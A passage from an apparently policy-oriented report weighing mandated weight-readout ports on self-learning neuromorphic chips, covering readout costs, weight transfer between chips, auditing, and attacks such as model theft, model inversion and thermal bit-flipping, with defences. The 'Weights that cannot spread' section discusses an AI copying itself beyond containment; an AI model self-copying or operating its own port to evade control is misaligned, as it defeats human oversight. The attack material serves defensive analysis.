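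*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Nourse and Quinn, 2026) reports that a network on SpiNNaker2 needed 5 to 12 microseconds per step. A run of 150 steps took less than 2 milliseconds and used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules. Preparing the chip, loading the network and reading off the results took more resources than such short runs themselves. These steps used 10 to 100 times as much energy as loading the same network onto an ordinary processor or graphics card. Nourse and Quinn did not measure readout separately, and a device that stays switched on would rarely have to repeat the loading.

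Nourse and Quinn's experiment also shows that records can take up memory the network needs. Each of the chip's small processors has about 92 kilobytes for its neurons, connections and settings, so they sent the recorded spikes and voltages to a separate 2-gigabyte memory chip. They still had to store lists of input spikes in advance, which limited the core of the network to 524 neurons in runs of 150 steps and 35 neurons in runs of 5,000 steps. A self-learning chip that logged its inputs in its own memory would have a similar trade-off between the length of the log and the size of the network.

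SpiNNaker2 can't record synaptic traces, so Nourse and Quinn calculated them in a simulation after checking that its spikes and voltages matched the chip's at every step. An inspector could do the same for other digital chips with reproducible arithmetic, without exporting every variable.

We found no measured figure for the area that a readout port would add to a self-learning chip. Sánchez and colleagues list capturing every event of interest within tight limits on size, weight and power as an open challenge even for monitoring circuits on ordinary chips.

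### ReckOn: learning with 0.8% more memory

Some chips use so few resources for learning that even a modest recording requirement could need more than the learning does. *ReckOn* (Frenkel and Indiveri, 2022) describes a digital chip with about 132,000 synapses, each with an 8-bit weight, on less than half a square millimetre of silicon. Starting from random weights, the chip learned to recognise hand gestures and spoken keywords.

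Learning from events that unfold over several seconds normally takes a lot of memory, because the chip has to track which earlier activity led to the result. The ReckOn chip saves memory by storing one trace per neuron instead of one per synapse, since it has far fewer neurons than synapses. It also rounds small weight changes up or down at random, so it doesn't need to store fractions. For example, a change of a tenth of a step can become a full step one time in ten. Together, these methods reduced the extra memory for learning to about 1 kilobyte, or 0.8% of the memory the chip would need without learning.

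Power rose much more than memory did. In the gesture task, the chip used 77 microwatts when it only recognised gestures and 135 when it was also learning.

A snapshot of the ReckOn chip would take little time or energy. The weights fill about 132 kilobytes, which a link of 1 megabit per second can carry in roughly a second. If a 10-milliwatt radio sent one copy a day, it would add about 0.3% to the energy the chip uses when learning continuously in real time (46 microwatts). But if a rule required the chip to hold a second copy of its weights while it kept learning, the chip would need almost twice as much memory. The copy would take about 120 times as much memory as the learning does. The chip would not need this extra memory if it could pause learning for a second while it sent the weights.

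An event log of weight updates would suit ReckOn poorly. The chip skips updates that would have no effect, which cut the update rate by 78% in a navigation task. That still leaves up to 29,000 updates in each one-millisecond step. At 4 bytes per update, the log could reach 116 megabytes a second, nearly as much as copying all the weights at every step. This is an upper limit, because many of the random updates leave the weight unchanged. A log of the inputs would be far smaller, and an investigator could recompute the learning from it if it also held enough information to reproduce the random choices.

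### The burden on small manufacturers

Kashif and colleagues warn that manufacturers of neuromorphic chips have small production runs and high initial engineering costs, especially for chips that mix analog and digital circuits. They expect local certification requirements to raise prices, reduce the choice of suppliers and slow the adoption of low-power hardware. Companies would have to pay for certification again in each jurisdiction. Kashif and colleagues give no cost figures, but if designing and certifying a port cost $1 million (an invented figure), it would add $100 to the cost of each chip in a run of 10,000 and 10 cents in a run of 10 million.

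Digital chips generally have most of the readout path already. BrainChip's users can save a learned model to a file, and a chip like ReckOn has to read its weights to compute with them. The manufacturer would mainly need to make the weight memory readable from outside the chip, document the data format and supply a tool to decode it.

The argument is weaker for analog chips. A chip that learned by the Tiki-Taka method would already have most of the readout path, though it might not be precise enough. Chips that only sum whole columns might need new switches, a more sensitive converter range and a procedure for calibrating both. Research chips such as TEXEL have large, flexible circuits, so they are a poor guide to how much energy, area and time readout would need.

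Much of the cost therefore depends on how a regulator words the rule. A small company could probably afford to provide one full readout on request, with operation paused and at a precision suited to its own devices. If the rule required frequent snapshots without interruption, the same company might have to add memory and converters that its product didn't otherwise need. If several jurisdictions accepted the same certificate, the company would pay for the tests only once.

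## Would an exported state tell an inspector how the chip will behave?

An exported state largely predicts the behavior of a digital chip with reproducible arithmetic, because a second chip loaded with a full copy of the state and given the same inputs will do what the first one did. The copy is a much weaker guide for an analog chip. When researchers moved networks between analog circuits, the networks lost anything from a percentage point or two of accuracy to most of it. How much this matters depends on whether the inspector wants to run the learned network elsewhere, explain a decision it has already made, or find out whether it has changed.

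### Running the learned network on another chip

Learned weights can stop working even without leaving the chip. In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018), a BrainScaleS-2 chip learned a simplified game of Pong with 1,024 synapses. After 50,000 rounds, it aimed the paddle well enough to return the ball from 85% of positions. The researchers then froze the weights and shuffled which physical neuron did which job, much as if they had loaded the weights into a chip with different neurons. Performance fell to 47%. Another 50,000 rounds of learning, which take about 25 seconds, raised it to 81%. The original weights had adapted to the neurons: where a neuron fired easily, learning had pushed the weights for its wrong moves lower. (The researchers also used three separate chips, but they moved only general settings between them and let each chip learn its own weights.)

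Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, moved weights from software to the BrainScaleS-1 wafer. Their network recognised five handwritten digits in images of 10 by 10 pixels. It scored 97% in software but 72% on the wafer, with wide variation across 130 runs. They then trained it further by recording the neurons' activity on the wafer, calculating corrections in software and writing the new weights back. After several tens of rounds, accuracy reached 95%. The weights changed only slightly, so two nearly identical weight files can perform very differently on the same hardware.

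Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, tested whether training done with some memristors carries over to others. In their system, memristors transform an incoming signal, and an output layer trained in software converts the result into an answer. They trained the output layer on one set of three memristors and used it, unchanged, with another set to recognise spoken digits. Accuracy was 28.2%, 67.8% or 81.8%, depending on which memristors were used for training. The set that gave 81.8% shared two of its three memristors with the set used for testing, so a completely new chip might do worse. An output layer trained on all three sets together reached 92.4%. A chip that learns in service can't be trained this way, because it has only its own circuits to learn from.

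A correction learned on one chip can increase the error on another. Suppose device mismatch shifts a circuit's output by a on chip A, and learning cancels the shift by adding −a. On chip B, where mismatch shifts the output by b, the copied correction leaves an error of b − a. If a and b are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared error on chip B is 2σ², twice what it would be without the correction.

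Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, derive a general version for chips that compute with light:

average error on the chip that learned ≈ (1 − f)ℓ₀

average error on other chips ≈ (1 + f)ℓ₀

Here ℓ₀ is the average squared error without any chip-specific correction, and f is the share of it that learning can remove. Learning raises the error on other chips by as much as it lowers the error on the first chip. This rule holds for small manufacturing errors. In one set of simulations, settings fitted to a single chip had a relative error of about one in a million on that chip and 13% on others. Settings trained on many simulated chips at once had an error of 8.5% on new chips.

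Differences between chips reduce accuracy less on tasks with only a few possible answers. Bashir and colleagues also trained simulated chips to detect forged banknotes. At low levels of manufacturing variation, settings fitted to one chip were more than 99.5% accurate on others. At the highest level, they were 67.9% accurate on other chips and at least 99.9% accurate on the chip they were fitted to.

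Some real networks also transfer with little loss. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) reports a drop of less than 2% for an image-recognition network that had already been trained to tolerate imprecise weights. Where the loss is larger, retraining usually recovers most of it. *Personalized Spiking Neural Networks with Ferroelectric Synapses for EEG Signal Processing* (2026) emulated a transfer from software to imprecise analog synapses by rounding each weight to one of three levels and adding 25% noise. After retuning, the network scored 79.1%, about 1.5 points below the original.

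### Running it in a simulator

An inspector may prefer to run the snapshot in software, where they can pause the network and examine any neuron. This works well if the simulator includes the individual chip's peculiarities. In *Precise deep neural network computation on imprecise low-power analog hardware*, Binas, Neil and colleagues (2016) measured how strongly each neuron on a chip responded to its input. They trained a network in software using those measured responses, then loaded it onto the chip, which classified every flower in the test set correctly. But the chip had only 21 neurons, and the test set had only about 30 flowers.

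Most simulators model a type of chip and then need adjusting to each unit. Quintana, Maryada and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Analog/Digital Neuromorphic Architectures*, built one for DYNAP-SE, the predecessor of DYNAP-SE2. Engineers can't read back the values of the chip's analog settings, so they must infer them from oscilloscope traces. Quintana and colleagues calibrated a single neuron and accepted that the others would differ from it by up to 20%. The mean squared error between simulated and measured traces was about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ for an excitatory synapse and ten times as large for an inhibitory one. Networks trained in the simulator gave similar results on the chip, but the tasks were simple, such as telling a handwritten 0 from a 1.

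Simulators can predict average accuracy closely. *ASiM* (2024) describes a model that predicted 91.84% accuracy for an analog in-memory chip whose measured accuracy was 91.70%. But an investigator usually needs to know what the chip would do with one particular input, and a simulator can match the chip's average accuracy while giving different outputs for many individual inputs.

In *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of five copies of a chip, all built with the same fixed weights, with those of the software version. They ran 4,078 small images of arrows through each copy ten times. Every copy came within 2.2 percentage points of the software's accuracy, but all five matched the software's answer in every test for only 90.3% of the images. The disagreements came mostly from neurons that had to compare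 two nearly equal voltages.

A simulator can therefore help by identifying fragile decisions. Suppose that the scores for two possible answers differ by a margin m, and that variation between chips shifts this margin by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chance that another chip gives the opposite answer is then Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. That is 50% when m is zero, 16% when m equals σ, and 2.3% when m is twice σ. If an investigator found that a robot's fatal decision had a margin close to zero, that would be important even if they couldn't reliably reproduce the decision.

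A weight file that omits the neurons' characteristics may not be enough to predict how the chip will behave. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they know a brain's wiring but not the properties of its cells. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* studies pairs of simulated networks that have the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. The wiring often wasn't enough to determine the activity. According to a 2024 seminar listing on World Wide, recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. Even on chips such as DYNAP-SE2, which can output only a few neuron voltages at a time, a short recording of well-chosen neurons might therefore make a weight snapshot much more useful.

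### Explaining a past decision

Kashif and colleagues base their account of auditing on a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. In a black-box audit, the auditor only submits inputs and observes outputs, and so can miss failures that appear only in the system's internal dynamics. In a white-box audit, the auditor also sees the weights and the activations (how strongly each neuron responds to a given input). The auditor can then calculate which small changes to an input would reverse a decision, or switch off part of the network to see whether an error disappears. An "outside-the-box" audit adds documents about the training data and development.

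An inspector auditing a decision made by a self-learning chip needs the weights from the time of that decision, because later learning may have altered them. On a digital chip, the inspector could recompute those weights from an earlier snapshot and a log of inputs.

An exported state would sometimes be easy to interpret without any special method. In the Loihi 2 object-recognition system, for example, each prototype was a copy of the features from one earlier frame. If the system had also logged when it added each prototype, an investigator could trace a wrong answer to the example that caused it.

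Networks whose knowledge is spread across many weights are much harder to explain. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reviews mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which internal computations produce a network's behaviour. The research it describes is limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks and depends on slow work by human specialists. One difficulty is that a single neuron often represents several unrelated concepts, which researchers try to separate with sparse autoencoders. These re-describe the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few features. But the activity can be divided into features in more than one way, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, so two auditors with the same snapshot could reach different explanations.

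Researchers have adapted some of these methods to spiking networks. Spike Activation Maps use the time between spikes to show which parts of an image influenced the result. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) instead looks for groups of neurons that fire together. The researchers ran 10,000 test images through a trained spiking network in software and identified, for each neuron, the group of neurons in the previous layer whose spikes were significantly correlated with its own. The more of that group fired together, the more likely the neuron was to fire. The activity reliably indicated the image's class only in the rare cases when a large part of the group fired at once. Noise and deliberately misleading images disrupted the pattern, especially in the early and middle layers.

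An auditor might use such disruptions to find where a decision went wrong. But the method detects correlations, and the researchers still plan to test whether the groups cause the behaviour. The method also needs the neurons' activity, not just their weights. Recording activity for 10,000 images, at four time steps each, takes 5 kilobytes per neuron, or about 41 megabytes for a layer of 8,192 neurons. An auditor with a digital snapshot could generate these recordings on another machine. If the chip continued to learn, the groups would probably change, because the researchers found that learning creates them. The auditor would then have to repeat the analysis for each snapshot.

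### Attractors and stability margins

Kashif and colleagues doubt that conventional explanations suit neuromorphic systems. They argue that auditors should analyse them as dynamical systems, by studying their attractors, oscillations and stability margins. An attractor is a condition that a system settles into from many starting points. A stability margin is how much disturbance the system can absorb before it settles somewhere else.

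In a learning synapse on the TEXEL chip, for example, the voltage drifts toward one of two end points, depending on which side of a threshold it is on. Its distance from that threshold is the stability margin, which the one-bit weight doesn't show.

This kind of analysis matters most in networks with feedback, where small errors can build up. In a hypothetical example, a neuron feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 0.95. After the input stops, the neuron's activity falls by 5% at each step and dies away. If its circuit amplifies signals by 10% more than the inspector assumes, the effective weight is 1.045 and the activity grows instead. Quintana and colleagues report that the parameters of analog neuron circuits typically vary by 10 to 20%. An inspector therefore couldn't confirm from the weights alone that such a network was stable, and would have to disturb the running chip and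 see whether it recovered.

Kashif and colleagues are right about networks of this kind, but they generalise too far. A system that compares an input with a list of prototypes has no important attractors to find, and an ordinary explanation works well. They also claim that a map of what a spiking network attended to would be "unintelligible in human time", although researchers have produced such maps for spiking networks in software. They don't apply their approach to a chip or suggest how large a stability margin should be. Because learning can move the attractors, the approach's results would describe the chip only at the time of the snapshot. To predict its behaviour a month later, an inspector would also need to know what inputs it would receive in the meantime.

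### Noticing that something has changed

An inspector can compare successive snapshots without understanding what the weights mean. On a digital chip, different hashes prove that something has changed, and subtracting one copy from the other shows which weights changed and by how much. In the Loihi 2 experiment, where prototypes never changed once written, new entries would indicate normal learning, while a change to an old entry would suggest a fault or tampering.

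On an analog chip, every weight reads slightly differently each time, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference counts. If each reading has random noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. If the noise is normally distributed and the inspector flags every difference above three of these standard deviations, a chip with a billion synapses would produce about 2.7 million false alarms. A threshold of six standard deviations would reduce them to about two, but the inspector would also miss a lot of learning. With the reading noise of 0.06 in the Tiki-Taka simulation, a weight would have to change by 0.51, over 40% of the typical range, to reach that threshold. Averaging 3,600 reads would lower the threshold to eight or nine times the smallest learning step.

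Averaging doesn't remove drift, which can even make a weight grow. Suppose a weight is the difference between the conductances of two phase-change devices, which are 20 and 18 units, so the weight is 2. The controller wrote the first device yesterday and the second a minute ago. Under the drift model described earlier, the first loses about 3% over the next day and the second about 30%, which leaves 19.4 and 12.6. The weight is now 6.8, more than triple its original value, without any learning. Besides logging write times, a manufacturer could include some devices that learning never updates, so that any change in them would have to come from drift or temperature.

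Temperature can change a chip's behaviour even if the stored weights stay the same. *Temperature-Resilient Analog Neuromorphic Chip in Single-Polysilicon CMOS Technology* (2024) reports that, without compensation, a chip's accuracy in recognising digits fell to 77.7% at 10 °C and 70.9% at 60 °C. A snapshot should therefore record the temperature at the time.

A large change in the circuits also doesn't always mean a large change in behaviour. In Bashir and colleagues' banknote simulation, the similarity between the manufactured circuit and the intended one fell from about 99% to between 27% and 37% as manufacturing errors grew, but the best training method still gave 93.7% accuracy at the highest level of error. A difference between two snapshots is therefore a good reason to run behavioural tests, but not enough on its own to justify withdrawing the product.

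### Are unreadable numbers worth keeping?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that exporting numbers in bulk isn't oversight. A regulator who receives a gigabyte of weights every day still doesn't know whether the product is safe, and the manufacturer can present the archive as proof of transparency. Kashif and colleagues, who want more oversight, concede that the internal states of neuromorphic systems may not be "meaningfully interpretable". This is a serious objection to any rule that treats an inspection as complete once a file is delivered.

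An exported state can be useful long before anyone can interpret the weights in it. Suppose that a household robot with a digital chip injures someone, and that its manufacturer has kept a snapshot from every day of the past year. Investigators can load a copy into an identical chip and repeat the accident with thousands of small variations. They can also find out when the robot learned the dangerous response. If the fault persisted once it appeared, they can test the middle snapshot, discard the half of the year that doesn't contain the change, and repeat until they find the day, which takes at most nine tests. The manufacturer can then restore other affected robots to an earlier state, and researchers can return to the files when they have better ways to interpret them.

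Much of this reply does not hold for analog chips. Restoring an earlier state is only approximate, even on the same hardware, as Schmidt and colleagues found with the analog settings of BrainScaleS-1. Loading old snapshots to find the day of the change would also overwrite the chip's state at the time of the accident.

If the accident destroyed the chip, investigators would have to use a different one, and the learned weights might work badly on it. Retraining it on correct answers could restore the accuracy but would tend to remove the fault the investigators wanted to study. They could instead train the replacement to imitate the lost chip's recorded answers. This would require a log of inputs and outputs, and the imitation would be reliable only for situations similar to those in the log.

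If the manufacturer didn't record how the individual neurons behaved, a future researcher won't be able to work it out from the weight file alone, even with better methods of analysis. Manufacturers could measure every chip before sale, as Binas and colleagues did with their 21 neurons, but this would take far longer on a large chip, and the measurements would become less accurate as the circuits aged. After an accident, the most informative record of an analog chip may be the chip itself. Investigators would need to stop it from learning, then measure and test it promptly, before drift changes the evidence.

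## Why do designers make parameters unreadable, and what would a port expose?

Designers hide a chip's parameters so that rivals can't steal an expensive model, strangers can't recover private data from it, and attackers can't change how it behaves. Safety may be another reason, since weights that nobody can copy can't spread. A required port would give little new access to an attacker with a good laboratory, who can often read the chip already. It would give much more to someone who has the device for an hour but no laboratory, and the most to a remote attacker if the port were connected to a network.

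### Theft of a trained model

*Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson, 2023) cites a projection that training one large AI model could cost as much as $500 million by 2030. Stealing the weights would be far cheaper than repeating the training. The survey covers chips that analyse radio signals, some of them military, so it also considers the risk of captured equipment. An enemy who recovered the weights from one receiver could use them to design signals that other receivers would misclassify.

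The $500 million figure overstates what is at stake in a small self-learning device. Its manufacturer would mainly want to protect the model loaded at the factory, which is the same in every unit. What one unit learns afterwards is worth less to a competitor, and on analog hardware it may work badly on any other chip. But a port that exposes the learned weights will often expose the factory model too. The exceptions are chips such as BrainChip's Akida, where only the last layer learns and a port could in principle expose only that layer.

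### Private data in the weights

Weights learned in use depend on the user's data, sometimes directly. In the Loihi 2 object-recognition experiment, each prototype was a processed copy of a single video frame. If a household robot learned faces in the same way, its memory would hold a description of every face it learned. Anyone with that memory and the network that processes the frames could test whether a particular person had been in the house.

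When a network's knowledge is spread over many weights, an attacker can try model inversion, in which a program starts with an arbitrary input and adjusts it until the network responds as it would to a chosen class. The result is a typical example of the class rather than a stored photograph, but if each class is one person, it may resemble that person's face.

Noise in analog hardware may not prevent model inversion, the reconstruction of training data from a trained model, although engineers have sometimes assumed it would. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated memristor chips, using images of digits, clothing and faces, and recordings of hand gestures. The method averages over many simulated versions of the noise to keep it from misdirecting the search. Random errors in the weights made the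 reconstructions worse. But shifts in the neurons' firing thresholds made them up to 51.8% closer to real images, on a standard measure of structural similarity, than reconstructions from the same simulated chip without those shifts. The network's accuracy did not indicate how much it leaked.

The method has to calculate how the network's output responds to small changes in the input, which requires the weights or a good substitute for them. A readout port would supply the weights. The tests used networks trained before deployment, so they don't establish how much a chip that had learned in somebody's home would reveal, but they give designers good reason not to rely on analog imprecision for privacy.

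### Tampering

An attacker who can write to a chip can make it less accurate or teach it a specific mistake. If the weights are supposed to stay fixed, the manufacturer can detect tampering by comparing their hash with the original file's. The weights of a self-learning chip are supposed to differ from the original, so a planted change could pass for learning. A log of weight updates would help if the attacker could not also write to it, because the planted change would have no matching entry.

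Many existing ports can write data as well as read it. JTAG, the standard test port, shifts data into and out of a chip, and engineers can write a chosen pattern of weights to the TEXEL research chip. An inspector needs only read access to take a snapshot, but a manufacturer needs write access to restore an earlier state. A rule meant to support both therefore has to allow a write path somewhere.

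Repeated reads can damage memristors. Lillis and colleagues call this the "obsolescence effect", and some researchers want to use it as a defence, because a thief who queried the chip too often would degrade the model. One careful inspection would probably add little wear, but a vandal with access to a read-only port could deliberately degrade the model by reading it over and over.

*Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack, in which frequent access to some memristors heats their neighbours until stored bits flip. In simulation, the attack flipped 70% of the targeted bits with fewer than 10,000 accesses. Nobody measured this on a physical array, and the result depends heavily on the materials and device spacing. Still, a manufacturer that fits a port would be wise to limit how often anyone can use it.

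### Weights that cannot spread

Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation suggests a very different reason to avoid readable weights. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) points out that thousands of identical digital systems can study different data and then pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Analog hardware can pass its knowledge to another machine only if that machine learns to imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

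Hinton also thinks people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. These two points imply a safety argument that Hinton doesn't spell out. An AI system bound to one piece of hardware couldn't copy itself to other machines or merge its knowledge with that of thousands of copies, and destroying the hardware would destroy what it had learned. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the opposite situation. Once even a limited group had a dangerous model's weights, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further.

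For a digital chip, the argument gives no reason to leave out a port, because the weights can be copied exactly anyway. On an analog chip, a port would lower the barrier to copying but not remove it. In *Hinton*, the gears to ascension (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests scanning the chip, loading the result into another, and then training the copy to imitate the original. This might well produce a better replica than imitation alone. The BrainScaleS-1 experiment makes the suggestion plausible, since further training restored most of the accuracy the network lost when it was transferred to the wafer.

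Readable weights might also make pooling possible. The following is an original and much simplified calculation. Suppose that n analog chips start with the same weights and that learning changes one particular weight on chip i by

s − aᵢ,

where s is the lesson common to all the chips and −aᵢ cancels that chip's own mismatch. The mismatches are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². In the average of all n changes, the mismatches largely cancel out and the common lesson remains. If an engineer loads the average into a new chip, the expected squared error is

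σ²(1 + 1/n).

An average from ten chips therefore has an error of 1.1σ², compared with the 2σ² calculated earlier for a copy from one chip. Real networks fit this calculation less well, because two chips can learn the same task with quite different weights.

None of this is a strong reason to keep ports off today's self-learning chips, which recognise a few dozen objects or gestures. It is also doubtful that the most capable AI systems will ever run on hardware that can't be copied. Hinton notes that digital computers can use backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, which scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. But if somebody did build a powerful analog learner, a regulator would have to choose between being able to inspect it and being able to contain it. A port that the AI system could operate itself would be especially hard to justify.

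### Why memristor chips are exposed without a port

Unlike ordinary working memory, memristors keep their contents when the power goes off, so a thief who steals a switched-off device can take as long as necessary to read it. In *SNNGX*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who can open the package, probe the circuits and read the stored weights without powering up the system.

The chip's own measuring circuits could also reveal its weights. To set a memristor accurately, a controller typically applies a pulse, reads the resulting conductance through a high-resolution converter and compares it with the target. Lillis and colleagues warn that anyone who can observe this process, for example during factory testing, can easily extract the weights. A chip with fixed weights gives observers few opportunities to do this, but a self-learning chip that checked its updates this way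 would create new ones throughout its life.

An attacker may also learn a network's structure from a chip's power consumption. In one simulation that Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues review, power measurements revealed the order and sizes of a small network's layers without access to the weights. In an experiment on a prototype Nvidia accelerator, researchers recovered a network's layout remotely, with an error rate below 1%. Neither attack recovered the weights, and the Nvidia prototype was not neuromorphic. Measurements on real memristor chips under realistic conditions are still scarce.

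### Scrambling the rows

*Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) proposes a "keyed permutor", a circuit that uses a secret key to scramble which input goes to which row of the array. The correct key sends every input to the row that holds its weights, so a thief who measured every conductance perfectly but lacked the key would still not know which input each row belonged to.

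The circuit swaps rows in groups of three and has a published figure of about 2¹⁰⁹ possible keys. This matches the arithmetic, since an array of 128 rows contains 42 groups of three, each with 6 possible orders, which gives 6⁴², or about 2¹⁰⁹. Trying every key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 20 trillion years. The large number of keys can be misleading, though, because if the groups are independent and an attacker found a way to check them one at a time, there would be at most 6 × 42 = 252 possibilities to try.

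Similar schemes have failed quickly. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues report a study that tested 176 set-ups based on 14 ways of disguising in-memory chips. An automated solver undid 90% of the set-ups within 1,000 seconds and 98% within about a day. Rahman and Burleson recommend changing the key periodically, which would presumably mean rewriting the weights in a new order each time.

Rahman and Burleson's circuit seems to add little overhead. In simulation, it increased the number of transistors by 2.34%, power by 9.8% and delay by 5.5%, although the power and delay figures may include a second feature, a pair of extra columns that hold a hidden mark of ownership. They set the weights in advance instead of training them, so they tested the circuit's effect on power and delay but not on accuracy or learning.

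The permutor hides the order of the rows but not the values in them. An inspector without the key could compare two snapshots and see that the weights had changed, as long as the key stayed the same, but could not run the network. Rahman and Burleson designed the ownership columns to look like ordinary weights, so the manufacturer would have to tell the inspector which columns to ignore.

### Encrypting a few important bits

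If every weight is encrypted, the chip has to decrypt them all before it can compute, which on a memristor array can mean rewriting the devices repeatedly. Wong and colleagues therefore encrypt only the most important bits in a spiking network. Their program searches the bits that determine whether each weight is positive or negative for the smallest set that would ruin the network's accuracy if flipped. Across five datasets, the set it found made up between 0.00005% and 0.016% of the weight bits.

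The secret key is the list of flipped positions. The chip corrects those bits as it computes, so it never has to write the decrypted weights back to the array.

This works against a thief who wants a functioning copy, but it offers little privacy because nearly all the weights remain readable. Wong and colleagues also assume that the thief can't retrain the network without the private training data, but a competitor with similar data might be able to repair it. Self-learning weakens the scheme further, because the program chooses the bits for one fixed set of weights, and different bits may matter after the chip has learned more. If a stolen copy could keep learning, that learning might also repair it.

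### Keys that come from the chip itself

A chip can also generate a key from its own manufacturing variation, using what engineers call a physical unclonable function. Singh, Zahoor and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar*, do this with the same memristor array that runs the network:

1. The controller applies a pulse that gives each memristor about a 50% chance of switching. Which ones switch depends on small differences between the devices.
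2. The controller applies a test pattern to the array and turns the resulting currents into a string of bits, which serves as the key.
3. The manufacturer encrypts the weights with this key and sends them to the user along with the test pattern.
4. The user's chip applies the pattern again, regenerates the key, decrypts the weights and writes them to the array.

Another chip would produce a different key from the same pattern. In the tests, the keys were fully repeatable, and their uniqueness score was 47.78%, close to the ideal of 50%. The demonstration of neural-network arithmetic used an array of only 16 by 16 devices.

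The scheme protects the weights on their way to the chip but not during use, when they sit decrypted on the array. It also works poorly for self-learning, because new weights start out unencrypted and regenerating the key on the same array would overwrite them unless the chip had first saved them elsewhere. Lillis and colleagues add that an attacker who probes a memristor array may learn the fingerprint, and they regard detecting such probing as a largely open problem.

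One proposal is to erase the data as soon as a sensor detects tampering. But a crash or a clumsy attempt at readout might also trigger the erasure, destroying evidence that accident investigators would need.

### What a port adds for different attackers

Lillis and colleagues distinguish attackers who can read individual memristors from those who can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and they put remote attackers in the second group. The table applies this distinction to a required port, and the entries in its last column are inferences.

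| Attacker | Options without a port | What a port could add |
|---|---|---|
| Well-equipped laboratory with the device | Probe the circuits, measure power use, read memristors with the power off | Speed, lower cost and less risk of damaging the chip |
| Repairer, thief or housemate with no laboratory | Use the device and observe its behaviour | A copy of the weights |
| Remote attacker, port not on any network | Submit inputs and observe outputs | Nothing directly |
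| Remote attacker, port reachable over a network | Submit inputs and observe outputs | A copy of the weights, possibly from many devices at once |

A networked port would let a remote attacker copy the model itself. Without a port, the attacker can still train an imitation by collecting enough inputs and outputs, but it would be less reliable in unfamiliar situations and would leave out hidden variables such as learning traces.

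A slow link gives some protection against the repairer or the housemate if the chip is so large that the transfer takes hours, but none if the chip is as small as ReckOn.

Manufacturers often disable their own test ports before sale because they already know the risk. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues warn that internal signals exposed for monitoring or debugging add risk unless properly safeguarded. A readout rule would require manufacturers to keep one such path working for the life of the product, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires them to limit external interfaces.

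### What happened to required access in telecoms

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires US telephone companies to design their networks so that police with legal authority can intercept calls. In October 2024, Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The group had possibly spent months inside the systems that handle court-authorised wiretaps. A joint statement from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, quoted by TechTarget, referred to data that American police had sought under court orders.

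The privacy group EPIC (2025) concluded that the hack succeeded "by exploiting a system telcos were required to create", which goes further than what officials told reporters. According to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024), the hackers got into the wiretap environment, but they penetrated dozens of companies and had wider aims. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that they obtained records of who had been communicating with whom, mostly in the Washington area, and in a limited number of cases tried to intercept specific people's texts and calls. Phone companies would keep call records even without a wiretap law. The hackers targeted and reached the required system, but these accounts don't establish that they got in through it, or that the companies would have been safe without it.

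The US communications regulator responded in January 2025 by ruling that CALEA also requires companies to protect this information from attackers. The industry tried to escape that obligation, and EPIC was still defending the ruling before the regulator that July. Drafters of a readout rule could include the security duty from the start.

The closest parallel to the wiretap system is probably an archive of snapshots rather than the port. A year of daily snapshots would help accident investigators, but it would also record what each household robot had learned about its owners, all in a single networked archive.

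### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a short argument against building outside control into its chips. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote it after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure its customers, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

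Nvidia objects to "kill switches" and other built-in controls that could disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. It argues that they create a single point of failure, that attackers would find and exploit them, and that a flaw wired into hardware is permanent. It cites the Clipper chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. But Nvidia supports diagnostics, performance monitoring and bug reporting if the user knows about them and agrees.

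### Is a read-only port different?

A supporter of readout could argue that an inspection port isn't a kill switch or a wiretap, because it can't turn anything off and doesn't listen to anyone. The first claim is mostly right, since nobody can use a port without write access to disable the chip by command or plant false weights. However, a good snapshot usually requires the chip to pause learning, and sometimes to stop working, so anyone who could trigger snapshots repeatedly could keep a robot paused.

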